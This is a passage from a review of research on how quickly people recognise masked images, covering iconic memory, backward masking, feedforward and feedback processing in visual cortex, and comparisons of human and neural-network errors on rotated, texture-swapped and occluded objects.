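People beat chance at 53 ms with every kind of mask, so the dispute gives little reason to doubt that observers in the 2018 experiment could see something. It matters more for claims about how quickly the brain recognises things.

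### What people report when nobody gives them a choice

People can score well on yes-or-no questions after seeing only a fragment of a picture. Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007), in *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, asked for descriptions instead. Twenty-two students saw 90 greyscale photographs of everyday scenes for 27 to 500 ms, each followed by a mask, and typed whatever they had seen. They had no time limit for typing and no hint of what to expect. Five other people then compared all 1,980 descriptions with the photographs, using a list of 105 attributes such as "building" and "animal". To check that these scorers weren't too generous, the researchers also gave them 220 descriptions paired with the wrong photograph, and the scorers consistently gave these low marks.

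After seeing a picture for 27 or 40 ms, people mostly wrote about light, dark and simple shapes. Somewhere between 40 and 67 ms, objects became more prominent in the descriptions than these features. Correct reports that a scene was outdoors became as prominent as the features at about 53 ms, and correct reports of most other kinds of scene did so between 67 and 80 ms. Part of this shift reflects what people choose to write, since someone who has recognised a chair has little reason to mention a dark rectangle.

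Viewers could describe objects in broad terms at shorter exposures than in narrow terms. At 27 ms, they were more likely to report correctly that something in the picture was a living creature than that it was an animal or a mammal. They described the people in the photographs almost as well at 107 ms as at 500 ms. Dogs and cats were among the things they recognised particularly badly at 107 ms compared with 500 ms.

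That last result is directly relevant to the 2018 task, but it may rest on only a few pictures. The statistical tests appear to treat the five scorers as the sample, so they show that the scorers agreed but provide little evidence about whether the result would hold for other photographs of dogs and cats. The photographs were also cluttered snapshots in which an animal might be small or half hidden.

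Some errors on unaltered photographs went consistently in one direction. After 40 ms, people who mentioned the setting tended to describe indoor scenes as outdoor ones, and some still did so after 107 ms. Almost half of the photographs showed indoor scenes, and nobody had asked participants to choose between indoor and outdoor. Fei-Fei and colleagues found no explanation in simple image properties such as overall brightness. People may have perceived an outdoor scene, or they may have written "outdoors" when unsure.

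Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025), in *Actions at a glance*, used the same method with 30 people and 70 photographs of everyday actions, such as making pottery in a workshop. Before collecting data, they registered the prediction that people would recognise the scene first, but people recognised it last. Participants reached a 50% score at about 60 ms for actions, 68 ms for objects and 84 ms for scenes, after adjustment for differences in difficulty between the photographs. Every photograph had a person at its centre, where vision is sharpest, which may have favoured actions.

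These thresholds put a 70 ms exposure close to the point where people begin to name things reliably without help. The scores of almost 90% in the animal task are consistent with this, because people can see more than they report in a free description. They leave things out, forget them while typing, or don't mention a vague impression that would have been enough to answer a direct question.

Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, asked people direct questions about scenes and measured the exposure at which they answered 75% correctly. In lecture slides on this work, Oliva gives as examples "is the scene open?", which concerns a global property (a feature of the whole scene), and "is the scene a forest?", which concerns a basic-level category (the everyday name people would normally use). The thresholds ranged from 19 to 67 ms, and performance stopped improving at about 100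 ms. People needed less exposure for global properties, although the two ranges overlapped. Reger and colleagues summarise the thresholds as roughly 30–40 ms for global properties and 30–70 ms for basic-level categories.

An unbiased observer who scores 75% has a d′ of about 1.35. At 70 ms, people would therefore reach at least that level on every question Greene and Oliva asked, with some room for improvement.

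### Why cat or dog is harder than animal or no animal

How early people can make a distinction seems to depend less on whether the labels are broad or narrow than on how similar the alternatives look. Loschky and Larson (2010) found that at SOAs below about 72 ms, people were better at telling natural scenes from man-made ones than at telling basic-level categories apart. But when one basic-level category was natural and the other man-made, as with a forest and a street, people treated the choice like one between natural and man-made scenes.

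A glimpse of fur, an eye or four legs helps an observer tell an animal from a street, but is little help in telling a cat from a dog, because both have these features. Telling them apart requires details such as the length of the muzzle or the shape of the ears, which take up a small part of the picture and may fall outside the centre of vision.

Signal detection theory describes this as a distance, d′, between the two categories. An unbiased observer who gets 85.6% right in the animal task has a d′ of about 2.1. If cats and dogs were only a third as far apart for the same observer at the same exposure, d′ would be 0.7 and accuracy would be 64%.

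A d′ from Potter's experiments can't be converted into an expected score on cats and dogs, because looking for a named picture in a stream makes different demands. Someone who knows that the target is a swan can look for anything swan-like, and the other pictures may be nothing like a swan. But they have to check each picture as it goes by, and a misleading glimpse of any of them can produce a false "yes". If the name comes only after the stream, they also have to remember what they saw.

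People are quicker still when they know exactly which photograph to expect. Delorme, Rousselet and colleagues (2004), in *Interaction of top-down and bottom-up processing in the fast visual analysis*, had 14 people alternate between looking for one known photograph and looking for any animal. Each picture appeared for 20 ms. Their fastest responses came 30 to 40 ms earlier when they were looking for the known photograph. A bright patch in a particular corner might be enough to recognise a known picture, but no single patch identifies all animals.

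People also seem to recognise some categories faster than others. In *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, a 2012 experiment on people's quickest eye movements, participants detected animals before they could identify a category of scene. This goes against the common view that people always take in the whole scene before the things in it. The researchers suggest that animals, like faces, may be a special case. If so, performance on the animal task overstates how well people recognise other kinds of object.

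Researchers disagree about whether people can detect an object before they know what kind of thing it is. In an experiment by Kalanit Grill-Spector and Nancy Kanwisher, summarised in *Seeing what things are* (Jarrett, 2005), people who failed to categorise an object on a given trial were no better than chance at saying whether there had been one, and vice versa. Identifying the object more precisely took about 65 ms longer. Fei-Fei and colleagues reply that the pictures without objects in that experiment were mostly random pixels, so people could learn to look for a blob in the middle. A cluttered photograph may have no such blob, and their own participants could often describe a shape before they could name it.

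### What accuracy after a short exposure can establish

Experiments like these measure how much useful information people have taken in by the time the mask takes effect. If people correctly classify 86% of images as animal or non-animal at an SOA of 44 ms, then the information that arrived in those 44 ms, plus any that the mask failed to disrupt, must be enough for that score. Such a result is valuable because it doesn't depend on any theory of how the brain recognises animals.

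The brain may need more than 44 ms to recognise a picture shown for 44 ms. Potter and colleagues compare vision to a car wash, where several cars can be inside at once. A new car might enter every minute even though each takes ten minutes to go through. Similarly, a stream can deliver a new picture every 13 ms while the brain is still working on several earlier ones. *The Time Course of Natural Scene Processing Revisited* raises a related objection to conclusions from Greene and Oliva's thresholds: people may need less exposure to see that a scene is natural than to see that it is a forest, but the brain may not make the first judgement any faster or with less effort.

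Accuracy alone also cannot identify the process that produced it. Potter and colleagues argue that signals take at least 50 ms to travel to higher visual areas and back, so recognition at 13 ms probably relies on the feedforward sweep. The team that used line masks explains why neither success nor failure at a short exposure would show whether recognition needs feedback. If a mask takes 10 ms to become fully effective, a 40 ms exposure gives the brain 50 ms to process the picture, which might be long enough for feedback. A strong mask might also slow the feedforward sweep, and people would then fail at 27 ms even if recognition needed no feedback.

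## What the brain can do before a mask arrives

Researchers who show people a picture for about 70 ms before a mask often assume that the brain has time only for the feedforward sweep. Elsayed and colleagues chose a short exposure partly to make people more like single-pass networks. The assumption holds only if masks stop recurrent processing while leaving the sweep intact, and if recurrent processing has done little by the time the mask appears. Recordings from monkeys and people give some support to the first condition, but the case for the second looks weaker.

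### What remains after a flash

The visual system keeps responding to a picture after it disappears. Receptors in the eye and cells further along the pathway stay active for a short time, and people typically feel that they still see the picture for another 100 to 200 ms.

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed that people can use what remains of an image after it disappears. He flashed grids of letters for 50 ms. When people tried to report all the letters in a grid of 12, they managed three to five. On other trials, a high, medium or low tone after the letters disappeared told people which row to report. When the tone came immediately, they could report about 75% of a row from a grid of nine. They didn't know in advance which row they would need, so about three-quarters of the whole grid must still have been available. When the tone came a second later, the advantage over reporting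 the whole grid had disappeared. This short-lived store, called iconic memory, helps explain how people could find animals with 94% accuracy after an unmasked flash of 20 ms.

Keysers (2000) found a similar effect in single brain cells. He showed macaque monkeys streams of pictures while recording from their temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway where some cells respond selectively to faces or other complex patterns. When he replaced 51 or 93 ms of each picture's time with a blank screen, the cells distinguished the pictures as well as before. People who watched such streams also recognised the pictures as well as before, although the streams seemed to flicker even with gaps as short as 23 ms. After a picture disappeared, the cells kept responding as if it were still there until the next one arrived. This would explain why accuracy in the animal task of Bacon-Macé and colleagues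 depended on the delay before the mask.

### What a mask does to the response

A mask might work by integration, where the visual system merges it with the picture, as in a double exposure. Or it might work by interruption, where it cuts off the processing of the picture partway. *Visual backward masking* describes theories that combine two such processes, but calls the mechanisms poorly understood. For some pairings of picture and mask, people perform worse with a short delay before the mask than with no delay, so a longer SOA doesn't always mean that people have seen more. A possible explanation is that a strong picture blocks the signals from an immediate mask, but its trace has faded too much to block those from a slightly later one.

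Kovács, Vogels and Orban (1995), in *Cortical correlate of pattern backward masking*, found direct evidence of interruption. They recorded from cells in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques that respond more strongly to some shapes than to others. The vast majority still responded selectively to masked shapes, even though neither monkeys nor people could tell those shapes apart. But the response was brief, because the mask either stopped it or replaced it with a response to the mask. The researchers could reliably tell the shapes apart from a single cell's activity only by adding up that activity over time, and the mask left fewer nerve impulses to add up.

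A shorter neural response is enough to cause errors. Suppose a cell fires independent impulses at a steady rate, and the rate is higher for one shape than for another. If a mask cuts the response to a quarter of its length, the difference between the two impulse counts falls to a quarter, but the random variation in each count falls only to half. The ratio of difference to variation, d′, therefore halves. A fall in d′ from 2 to 1 would lower accuracy in an unbiased two-label choice from 84% to 69%. This calculation involves no feedback, so people's errors after a masked glimpse may come partly from a shortened first response, and a researcher can't assume that missing recurrent processing caused them.

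Cells in the temporal cortex can distinguish between pictures shown for only 14 ms each. In *The speed of sight*, Keysers, Xiao and colleagues (2001) showed macaques streams of unrelated pictures at 14 to 222 ms each and recorded from cells there that respond to complex patterns. At the fastest speed, 65% of the cells still distinguished between pictures. Five people who tried to detect or remember pictures in similar streams beat chance at every speed tested, from 14 to 111 ms per picture, and single cells performed about as well as the people did. However, the masks were other pictures in the stream, and the dispute over recognition at 13 ms suggests that pictures may interrupt one another only weakly.

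Activity recorded from human visual cortex after a masked picture can mix responses to the picture and the mask, which can make the two hard to separate. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (2025) describes recordings from four small electrode arrays in a region that responds to objects. The researchers trained a computer to identify the kind of picture a person had seen for 16 ms from this activity. Even without a mask, it beat chance for only two of the four arrays. In one of those two, 99% of the recorded signals also responded to the mask alone, compared with 5% in the other.

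### Masks and returning signals

Some of the best evidence that masks interfere with recurrent processing comes from experiments on how people separate a shape from its background. Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eye, respond at first to simple features such as the orientation of a line. Their activity later changes depending on whether the line belongs to a shape or the background. Each cell responds to only a small patch of the image, so this change depends on signals from other cells.

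*Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* summarises an experiment in which monkeys saw such shapes followed by a mask. At intermediate SOAs, V1 cells still distinguished orientations, but the later signal separating shape from background weakened. Whether the monkeys detected the shape, as shown by their eye movements, depended more closely on this later signal than on how well the cells distinguished orientations.

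*Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme, 2007) found a similar pattern in people. A mask disrupted late activity in early visual areas, which probably reflects recurrent processing. Earlier activity linked to the feedforward sweep survived, even when people's answers were no better than guesses. The researchers concluded that masks work at least partly by disrupting recurrent processing. Another scalp-recording experiment, *Automatic Detection of Orientation Contrast Occurs at Early but Not Earliest Stages*, compared people who saw masked patterns with people who saw unmasked ones. The mask made no detectable difference to signals between 70 and 110 ms after the pattern appeared, and its effects showed only from about 250 ms.

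A mask can therefore weaken recurrent signals without visibly changing the sweep, but how much it weakens them may depend on the SOA. The mask used by Fahrenfort and colleagues could reduce people to guessing, whereas people looking for animals with an SOA of 63 or 71 ms would probably still be right almost 90% of the time. A mask that impairs performance so little may also leave much of the recurrent processing intact.

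Researchers also disagree about whether feedback is needed to explain masking. Supèr and Romeo (2012), in *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*, built a computer model in which cells suppress their neighbours. When a mask appeared and disappeared, it triggered enough suppression to weaken the model's response to a brief picture, and the model reproduced several known masking results. Suppression between neighbours could therefore explain those results, but the model doesn't show that the brain works this way.

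Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2000) argue that some kinds of masking need feedback. They showed people a target and a mask together, then removed the target and left the mask on the screen. They found an early effect that depended on physical conditions such as brightness, and a later one that depended on attention, including how many items were in the display. They argue that feedforward theories can't explain these results. In their account, higher areas form a tentative interpretation and send signals back to earlier areas. If the earlier areas are by then responding only to the mask, the returning signals don't match their activity, and the person sees the mask instead of the target.

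On this account, feedback still returns to the early areas after a mask appears, but the mask changes the activity it meets there. A 70 ms exposure would isolate the feedforward sweep only if the mask's signals reached those areas before the feedback did.

### How much time 70 ms provides

Good evidence supports the traditional view that processing is mostly feedforward for roughly the first 150 ms after a picture appears. In recordings from macaques, a 20 ms sample near the start of a temporal-cortex cell's response carried up to 65% of the information available in 400 ms. Each visual area seems to need only 10 to 20 ms before passing on useful signals, so a chain of areas could identify many pictures without waiting for feedback. This is consistent with the 150 ms scalp signals that VanRullen reviews.

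Accuracy in the animal task also fits this view, since people did not do reliably better at an SOA of 106 ms than at 44 ms. If they had needed a slow round of feedback to recognise an animal, the extra 62 ms should have helped. Supporters of the traditional view can accept that recurrent processing happens early, as long as it does little to help people recognise easy pictures.

However, the 150 ms is a processing time and the 70 ms is an exposure duration. Caplette and Gosselin (2026) point out in *Time²* that researchers often confuse the two. Processing continues after a mask appears at 70 ms, because the mask's signals also take time to travel. If they travel as fast as the picture's, each visual area has about 70 ms to respond to the picture before the mask's signals reach it. Feedback can return to an area before they do if the round trip takes less than 70 ms.

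In scalp recordings by Xie and colleagues, information about the picture appeared after about 70 ms and effects of recurrent processing after about 100 ms. If the signals from a mask also took 70 ms, a mask shown at 63 ms would begin to interfere at about 133 ms, leaving roughly 33 ms of undisturbed recurrent processing. This period may be longer, because Xie and colleagues measured recurrent processing by comparing an early mask with a late one, which can't detect recurrent processing that happens before the early mask takes effect.

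More direct estimates also suggest that feedback is fast enough. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (Zhaoping, 2026) collects measurements of the delay between feedforward and feedback signals. These include 11 ms from magnetic recordings of brain activity, 10 to 40 ms from magnetic stimulation of a motion area, and 30 to 40 ms from recordings of signals returning to V1 from V4, an intermediate visual area. Potter and colleagues assume a longer round trip of at least 50 ms to higher areas and back, but even that could fit into 63 ms.

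### Dots that seem to tilt the wrong way

Feedback that arrives in time may still not change what people report. In an October 2026 preprint, Zhaoping used an illusion to test whether it does. If a black dot and a white dot lie close together on a grey background, people looking slightly away from them tend to see the pair tilted at right angles to its true direction. This doesn't happen with two black dots or two white ones.

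Zhaoping explains the illusion by how V1 cells respond. Some respond best to an edge with light on one side and dark on the other. A black-and-white pair of dots excites such a cell when the dots lie on opposite sides of the edge, so the cell signals a line at right angles to the pair. The same cell responds to two dots of one colour lying along that line. Other V1 cells respond only to pairs of the same colour, so their activity would show which kind of pair was present. If their signals don't get through, the better guess is a tilt along the signalled line, which is wrong for a black-and-white pair.

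Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, proposes that only a small part of the information in V1 goes forward to later areas in the first sweep. People recognise about 40 bits of visual information per second, out of roughly a megabyte per second that leaves the eyes. In this theory, when the first signals are ambiguous, later areas send feedback to V1 for more information. The V1 activity that each interpretation would produce is then compared with the actual activity. Most of this feedback serves the centre of vision, which would explain why the illusion normally appears only away from the centre. If a mask arrives before the feedback, people should see the illusion in the centre too.

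On each trial, fifteen people saw a disc of dot pairs for 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 or 100 ms. The disc was about 13° wide, nearly the size of the pictures in the 2018 experiment. A dense pattern of black and white squares then replaced it until they pressed one of two buttons to report whether most pairs tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. The analysis used 2,128 trials from each person. All fifteen had practised on pairs of the same colour, and six other volunteers never performed well enough in practice to continue.

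At 10 ms, people were right about 60% of the time with same-colour pairs, but reliably less than 50% of the time with black-and-white ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower score means that people had evidence for the wrong answer. Their score on black-and-white pairs was close to 50% at 20 ms, slightly but reliably above it at 30 ms, and nearly perfect at 100 ms.

Zhaoping also mixed the two kinds of pair in one disc. At 10 and 20 ms, people did better when the black-and-white pairs tilted at right angles to the others, because the illusion made all the pairs appear to tilt the same way. Beyond 30 ms, they did better when all the pairs really did tilt the same way.

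To separate the contributions of feedforward and feedback signals, Zhaoping fitted a model to the scores. With slightly simplified notation, it is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−(F + B)))

F = F_max · [1 − exp(−t/T_F)]

B = B_max · [1 − exp(−(t/T_B)²)]

where t is the exposure duration, F is the feedforward evidence and B is the feedback evidence. A further term keeps B close to zero until t passes T_F. The fit gave a T_F of 16.6 ms. F_max was 0.80 for same-colour pairs and −0.48 for black-and-white ones, where the minus sign means evidence for the wrong answer. B_max was 5.97 for both. But T_B was 35 ms for same-colour pairs and 90 ms for black-and-white ones, which Zhaoping takes to mean that overturning a first impression takes longer than confirming it.

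With these six fitted values, the model came within one standard error of most of the 24 average scores. The table shows the accuracy these values give with and without the feedback term. Zhaoping tested exposures shorter and longer than 63 ms, but not 63 ms itself.

| Exposure | Same colour, full model | Same colour, no feedback | Black and white, full model | Black and white, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
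| 10 ms | 59% | 59% | 45% | 45% |
| 20 ms | 88% | 64% | 48% | 42% |
| 30 ms | 98% | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| 63 ms | Over 99% | 69% | 86% | 38% |

Zhaoping says in some passages that feedback begins to dominate at 20 ms and in others that it does so at 30 ms. Exposures of 63 or 71 ms are well beyond both, so if the same holds for photographs of animals, they don't isolate the feedforward sweep.

### How far the dots can be trusted

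Zhaoping inferred the feedback from button presses, not brain recordings. The preprint's comparison model, which had six parameters but only a feedforward stage, fitted the scores much worse, mainly because it couldn't produce evidence that favoured first the wrong answer and then the right one. A feedforward model with two channels, one fast but misleading and the other slower but accurate, might fit as well as the feedback model. The scores show that better evidence takes longer to become available, but not which route it takes through the brain.

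Other evidence also suggests that the second stage is feedback. Zhaoping's theory predicted the illusion under masking before the experiment, and an earlier experiment confirmed a similar prediction about an illusion of depth. Researchers who traced nerve connections in marmoset monkeys found that feedback to V1 from recognition areas was about ten times denser for the centre of vision than for the periphery. This makes feedback a plausible explanation but does not rule out a slower feedforward channel.

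The model also wrongly predicts nearly equal scores for the two kinds of mixed disc at 20 ms, because its evidence from black-and-white pairs is close to zero. People did reliably better when those pairs tilted at right angles to the others, so the illusion still influenced them more than the model predicts. Zhaoping also did not monitor where people were looking, which matters because the theory is about the centre of vision.

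All the evidence comes from well-practised observers in one laboratory, who judged a single property of simple dots. Recognising a dog probably involves later visual areas than judging a tilt, and feedback from those areas could take longer to return. The feedforward sweep may also carry more useful information about a dog than about a pair of dots. Either difference would make the traditional view more accurate for photographs than for Zhaoping's dots.

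Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, studied more realistic images, including some that monkeys recognise but feedforward networks do not. As Zhaoping notes, they found that information about hard-to-recognise objects, such as partly hidden ones, took longer to emerge in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. This delay is expected if recurrent processing helps with difficult images, but it might also occur because weak feedforward signals take longer to add up.

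Zhaoping's model suggests another reason why accuracy levels off in the animal task. A mask that appears after 40 ms or more may do little harm to an easy discrimination because feedback has already confirmed the first impression. On the traditional view, accuracy levels off because people never needed the feedback. The scores fit both explanations.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about misleading pictures. In the fitted model, feedback reaches 96% of its full strength by 63 ms for same-colour pairs, but only 39% for black-and-white ones. A mask at that point would barely affect how people see a picture that gives the right first impression, but it would cut short the correction of a wrong impression. If adversarial images mislead the first sweep as the black-and-white dots seem to, a person who sees one for 63 ms would partly correct the error through feedback, which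 a single-pass network lacks.

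## People and networks tested on the same difficult photographs

If a short exposure makes people process images like single-pass networks, people who get only a glimpse should start to fail on the same pictures as networks, even when nobody has altered those pictures to fool a machine. Several teams have tested this by showing people and networks the same difficult images, such as objects at odd angles, distorted photographs and partly hidden objects.

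### Objects at odd angles

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, used 3D computer models to make pictures of 51 objects, including a canoe, a corkscrew and an acoustic guitar. The 147 images showed each object upright and in one or two unusual poses, without a background. Twelve people saw images for 40 ms each and twelve others for 150 ms. Half a second of flickering coloured squares followed each image, then two labels appeared, and people could take as long as they liked to choose. Everyone later judged the same images again with unlimited viewing, and took two seconds on average.

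The researchers gave the same test to five networks from 2020 to 2022. For each image, a network's answer was whichever of the two labels it scored higher. In an earlier test of 37 networks, these five had been among the best at recognising rotated objects.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited viewing | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
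| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Best of the five networks | 100% | 70.1% |

With unlimited viewing, rotation did not affect people's accuracy, but it lowered the networks' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. At 40 ms, people did about as badly on rotated objects as the networks. The 2018 experiment used exposures of 63 and 71 ms, which lie between the two that Ollikka and colleagues tested, so people would probably score between 70% and 88% on rotated objects at those exposures.

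The match at 40 ms is weaker evidence than it looks. People's accuracy on rotated objects falls from 99% with unlimited viewing towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, as the exposure gets shorter. At some exposure it must therefore equal the score of any network between those two figures. The more accurate the network, the longer that exposure would be.

Ollikka and colleagues had chosen the poses using a sixth network, EfficientNet, which recognised the object in 51 of the rotated images and got the other 45 wrong. The other five networks averaged 80.0% correct on the images EfficientNet recognised and 54.2% on those it got wrong, so images that were hard for one network tended to be hard for the rest. People showed no reliable difference between the two sets, even when hurried. Judging by the number of trials, the standard error of that difference at 40 ms was only about 5 percentage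 points, so a gap as large as the networks' 26 points would have been obvious.

The choice of labels may have exaggerated this contrast. When EfficientNet had misclassified an image, its incorrect label became the wrong option, so for one view of the canoe, people had to choose between "canoe" and "toaster". Someone who had glimpsed a long, thin shape could rule out a toaster without recognising a canoe. A network trained on similar photographs might score "toaster" as highly as EfficientNet did.

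Ollikka and colleagues also looked at individual errors. Networks took a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matches, while most people got it right after 40 ms. Hurried people struggled with a jellyfish that every network recognised. The alternative was a lampshade, which has a similar outline, and people may not have had time to see the pattern on the jellyfish's body. The researchers suggest that people with little time rely on overall structure and networks on details. They base this on a few examples and say a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

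### Counting shared errors

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on entirely different images. They may also fail on some of the same images by coincidence, and the less accurate they are, the more often that will happen. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. It adapts Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

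κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two observers each get 80 out of 100 images right. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be right on 64 images and wrong on 4, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they actually agree on 76 images, then κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They then share 8 errors, which is a quarter of the way from the 4 expected by chance to the 20 they would share if they always failed on the same images.

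A κ of 0 means that the observers share as many errors as chance predicts, and a negative κ means that they share fewer. A κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same images. If both observers are 80% accurate, the lowest possible κ is −0.25, which occurs when they have no errors in common.

Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be, because the less accurate observer must make some errors alone. In one of the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%. A person and a network with those scores could not have a κ above 0.56, even if the network failed on every image that the person did. κ also counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. This cannot happen when there are only two labels, but with 16, one observer may call a cat a bottle while the other calls it a chair.

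### What people and networks share

Geirhos and colleagues used data from ten people who saw each image for 200 ms and picked one of 16 labels for it. In the largest set of images, software had replaced each object's texture with one from another photograph. The people and the networks each classified 1,280 of these images.

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
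| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

People shared far more errors with one another than with any of these networks. If two equally accurate observers erred independently on 1,280 images, κ would be within about 0.05 of zero 95% of the time. The κ values between people and networks, averaged over several people, are only just outside that range. Even the person whose errors best matched CORnet-S's had a lower κ with it than any two people had with each other.

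Geirhos and colleagues used only 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. With so few images, κ can easily be 0.15 above or below zero by chance. The κ between people and networks was close to zero on the line drawings and higher on the silhouettes. The silhouettes were also the only image set on which networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs made more human-like errors.

CORnet-S is especially relevant to the idea that networks differ from people because they process an image in only one pass. Its designers added recurrent processing to imitate the primate visual system, but its errors were no closer to human ones than those of ResNet-50, a single-pass network. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that recurrence does not necessarily change a network's behaviour. All these networks, which date from 2012 (AlexNet) to 2019, are now of historical interest.

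People saw each image for 200 ms in that experiment, long enough for considerable recurrent processing. If that extra processing made their errors differ from a network's, a shorter exposure should have made the errors more similar. Ollikka and colleagues calculated κ for people who had seen the rotated objects for 40 ms, and the networks still agreed with one another reliably more than they did with people.

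That comparison is less decisive because guessing lowers κ. If a hurried person recognises 40% of the rotated objects and guesses the rest, they will score 70%, close to what people got. Even if a network with the same score recognises every object that the person does, the two will agree on only 70% of the images, because each guess has an even chance of matching the network's result. Their expected agreement is 58%, so κ would be at most 0.29. Networks give the same answer every time they see an image, so random guessing doesn't lower the agreement between two networks. A low κ between hurried people and networks could therefore come partly from blind guesses. Guessing is less of a problem with 16 labels, because nearly all blind guesses are wrong and so count as agreement whenever the other observer also fails.

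### How long each picture needs

People and networks may find pictures hard for the same reasons, even if they rarely fail on exactly the same pictures. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured how long people needed to see each of 4,771 photographs of household objects. Each photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms, or for 10 seconds, and was followed by a mask. People then chose from a list of 50 object names, with no time limit.

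The minimum viewing time of a photograph is the shortest exposure at which more than half of the people who see it can identify the object. Averages over many images hide how much this time varies. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people choosing among about seven options reached 92% of their two-second accuracy by 100 ms. Yet for some photographs in the collection that Mayo and colleagues used, most people could not identify the object even at 250 ms. These photographs often had unusual lighting or something covering part of the object.

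The data set contains 200,382 judgements from 2,647 online workers, but only seven people saw each photograph at each exposure. If 40% of all people could identify an object at 50 ms, at least four out of seven randomly chosen people would still identify it 29% of the time. The minimum viewing time for any single photograph is therefore a rough estimate, though averages over hundreds of photographs are much more reliable.

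When Mayo and colleagues repeated the test with 12 people and 200 photographs in a laboratory, accuracy at the shortest exposure, 17 ms, was half what it had been online. High-speed camera recordings suggested that some home monitors showed the picture for about twice as long as intended. At 10 seconds, the laboratory group was right almost every time and did about ten percentage points better than the online group, probably because they had fewer distractions.

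Most networks also did much worse on photographs with long minimum viewing times. Mayo and colleagues defined difficulty from human answers alone, so their measure did not guarantee this result. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, lost the least accuracy. People in the laboratory classified even the hardest photographs almost perfectly when they had 10 seconds.

Mayo and colleagues then found that one network, a ResNet-50, had learned the photographs that were harder for people later in training. It also reached its final answer for them in later layers, and a smaller adversarial perturbation was enough to change that answer. Together, the three measurements could sort photographs into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal groups. Some of the same photographs are therefore difficult for both people and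 this network, but most of what makes a photograph slow for people to recognize is still unexplained.

This is compatible with the low values of κ on altered textures. Both people and networks may fail more often when an object is half hidden or badly lit. Swapping textures can still make their errors differ if networks depend on texture more than people do.

### Distorted and partly hidden objects

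Geirhos and other colleagues had also compared people with networks on distorted photographs. Their 2017 paper, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, found people more robust to the distortions, according to Mayo and colleagues. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that networks were catching up on many kinds of distortion. Ollikka and colleagues, who summarise the 2021 experiment, offer two reasons why their own result was less favourable to networks. First, blur and colour changes mostly affect local details, while rotation changes the overall structure of the image. Second, the 2021 experiment allowed people only 200 ms, followed by a mask. On rotated objects, 150 ms was not enough for people to reach their full accuracy, so a network that matches people at 200 ms may still do worse than people who can keep looking.

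King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, compared the effects of differently coloured stripes drawn across 80 photographs. The stripes were black, matched a colour in the object, or matched a colour in the background. People saw a striped photograph for 150 ms, then a mask, then an unstriped photograph for 150 ms. They had up to three seconds to say whether both photographs showed the same kind of object. The researchers analysed results from 165 of the 240 participants, excluding those who did badly on the task or on attention checks.

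People were right on 93.0% of trials without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object-coloured stripes and 85.5% with background-coloured stripes. The difference between black and background-coloured stripes was only just statistically reliable. The difference between object-coloured and background-coloured stripes was not statistically reliable, although King and colleagues list it among their findings.

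Older convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black stripes and best with background-coloured ones. Most transformers, a newer type of network that can compare distant parts of an image directly, did slightly worse with background-coloured stripes, as people did. Background-coloured stripes may make it harder for people to separate the object from its surroundings, while black stripes, which don't belong in the scene, may disrupt convolutional networks more.

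Overall scores from this experiment can't show whether people or networks are better, because the networks had to choose among 1,000 labels while people only had to compare two pictures. The ranking of the stripe colours is easier to compare, since people and networks were tested on the same stripes. It suggests that a network's design may affect how human-like its errors are. People had 150 ms, though, so the result doesn't show whether they would follow the same pattern at 63 ms.

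### Models that handle text as well as images

Ollikka and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Six of them were chatbot models that received each image with the question "What's in this image?" and the two labels. The seventh, SigLIP, scored how well each label matched the image. The results on rotated objects varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy on rotated objects |
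|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

These scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, which have since had several generations of successors. People who saw the images for 40 ms did about as well as networks trained only to label images, but far worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came close to people with unlimited viewing. So even among these older models, a short exposure doesn't bring people down to the level of machines in general.

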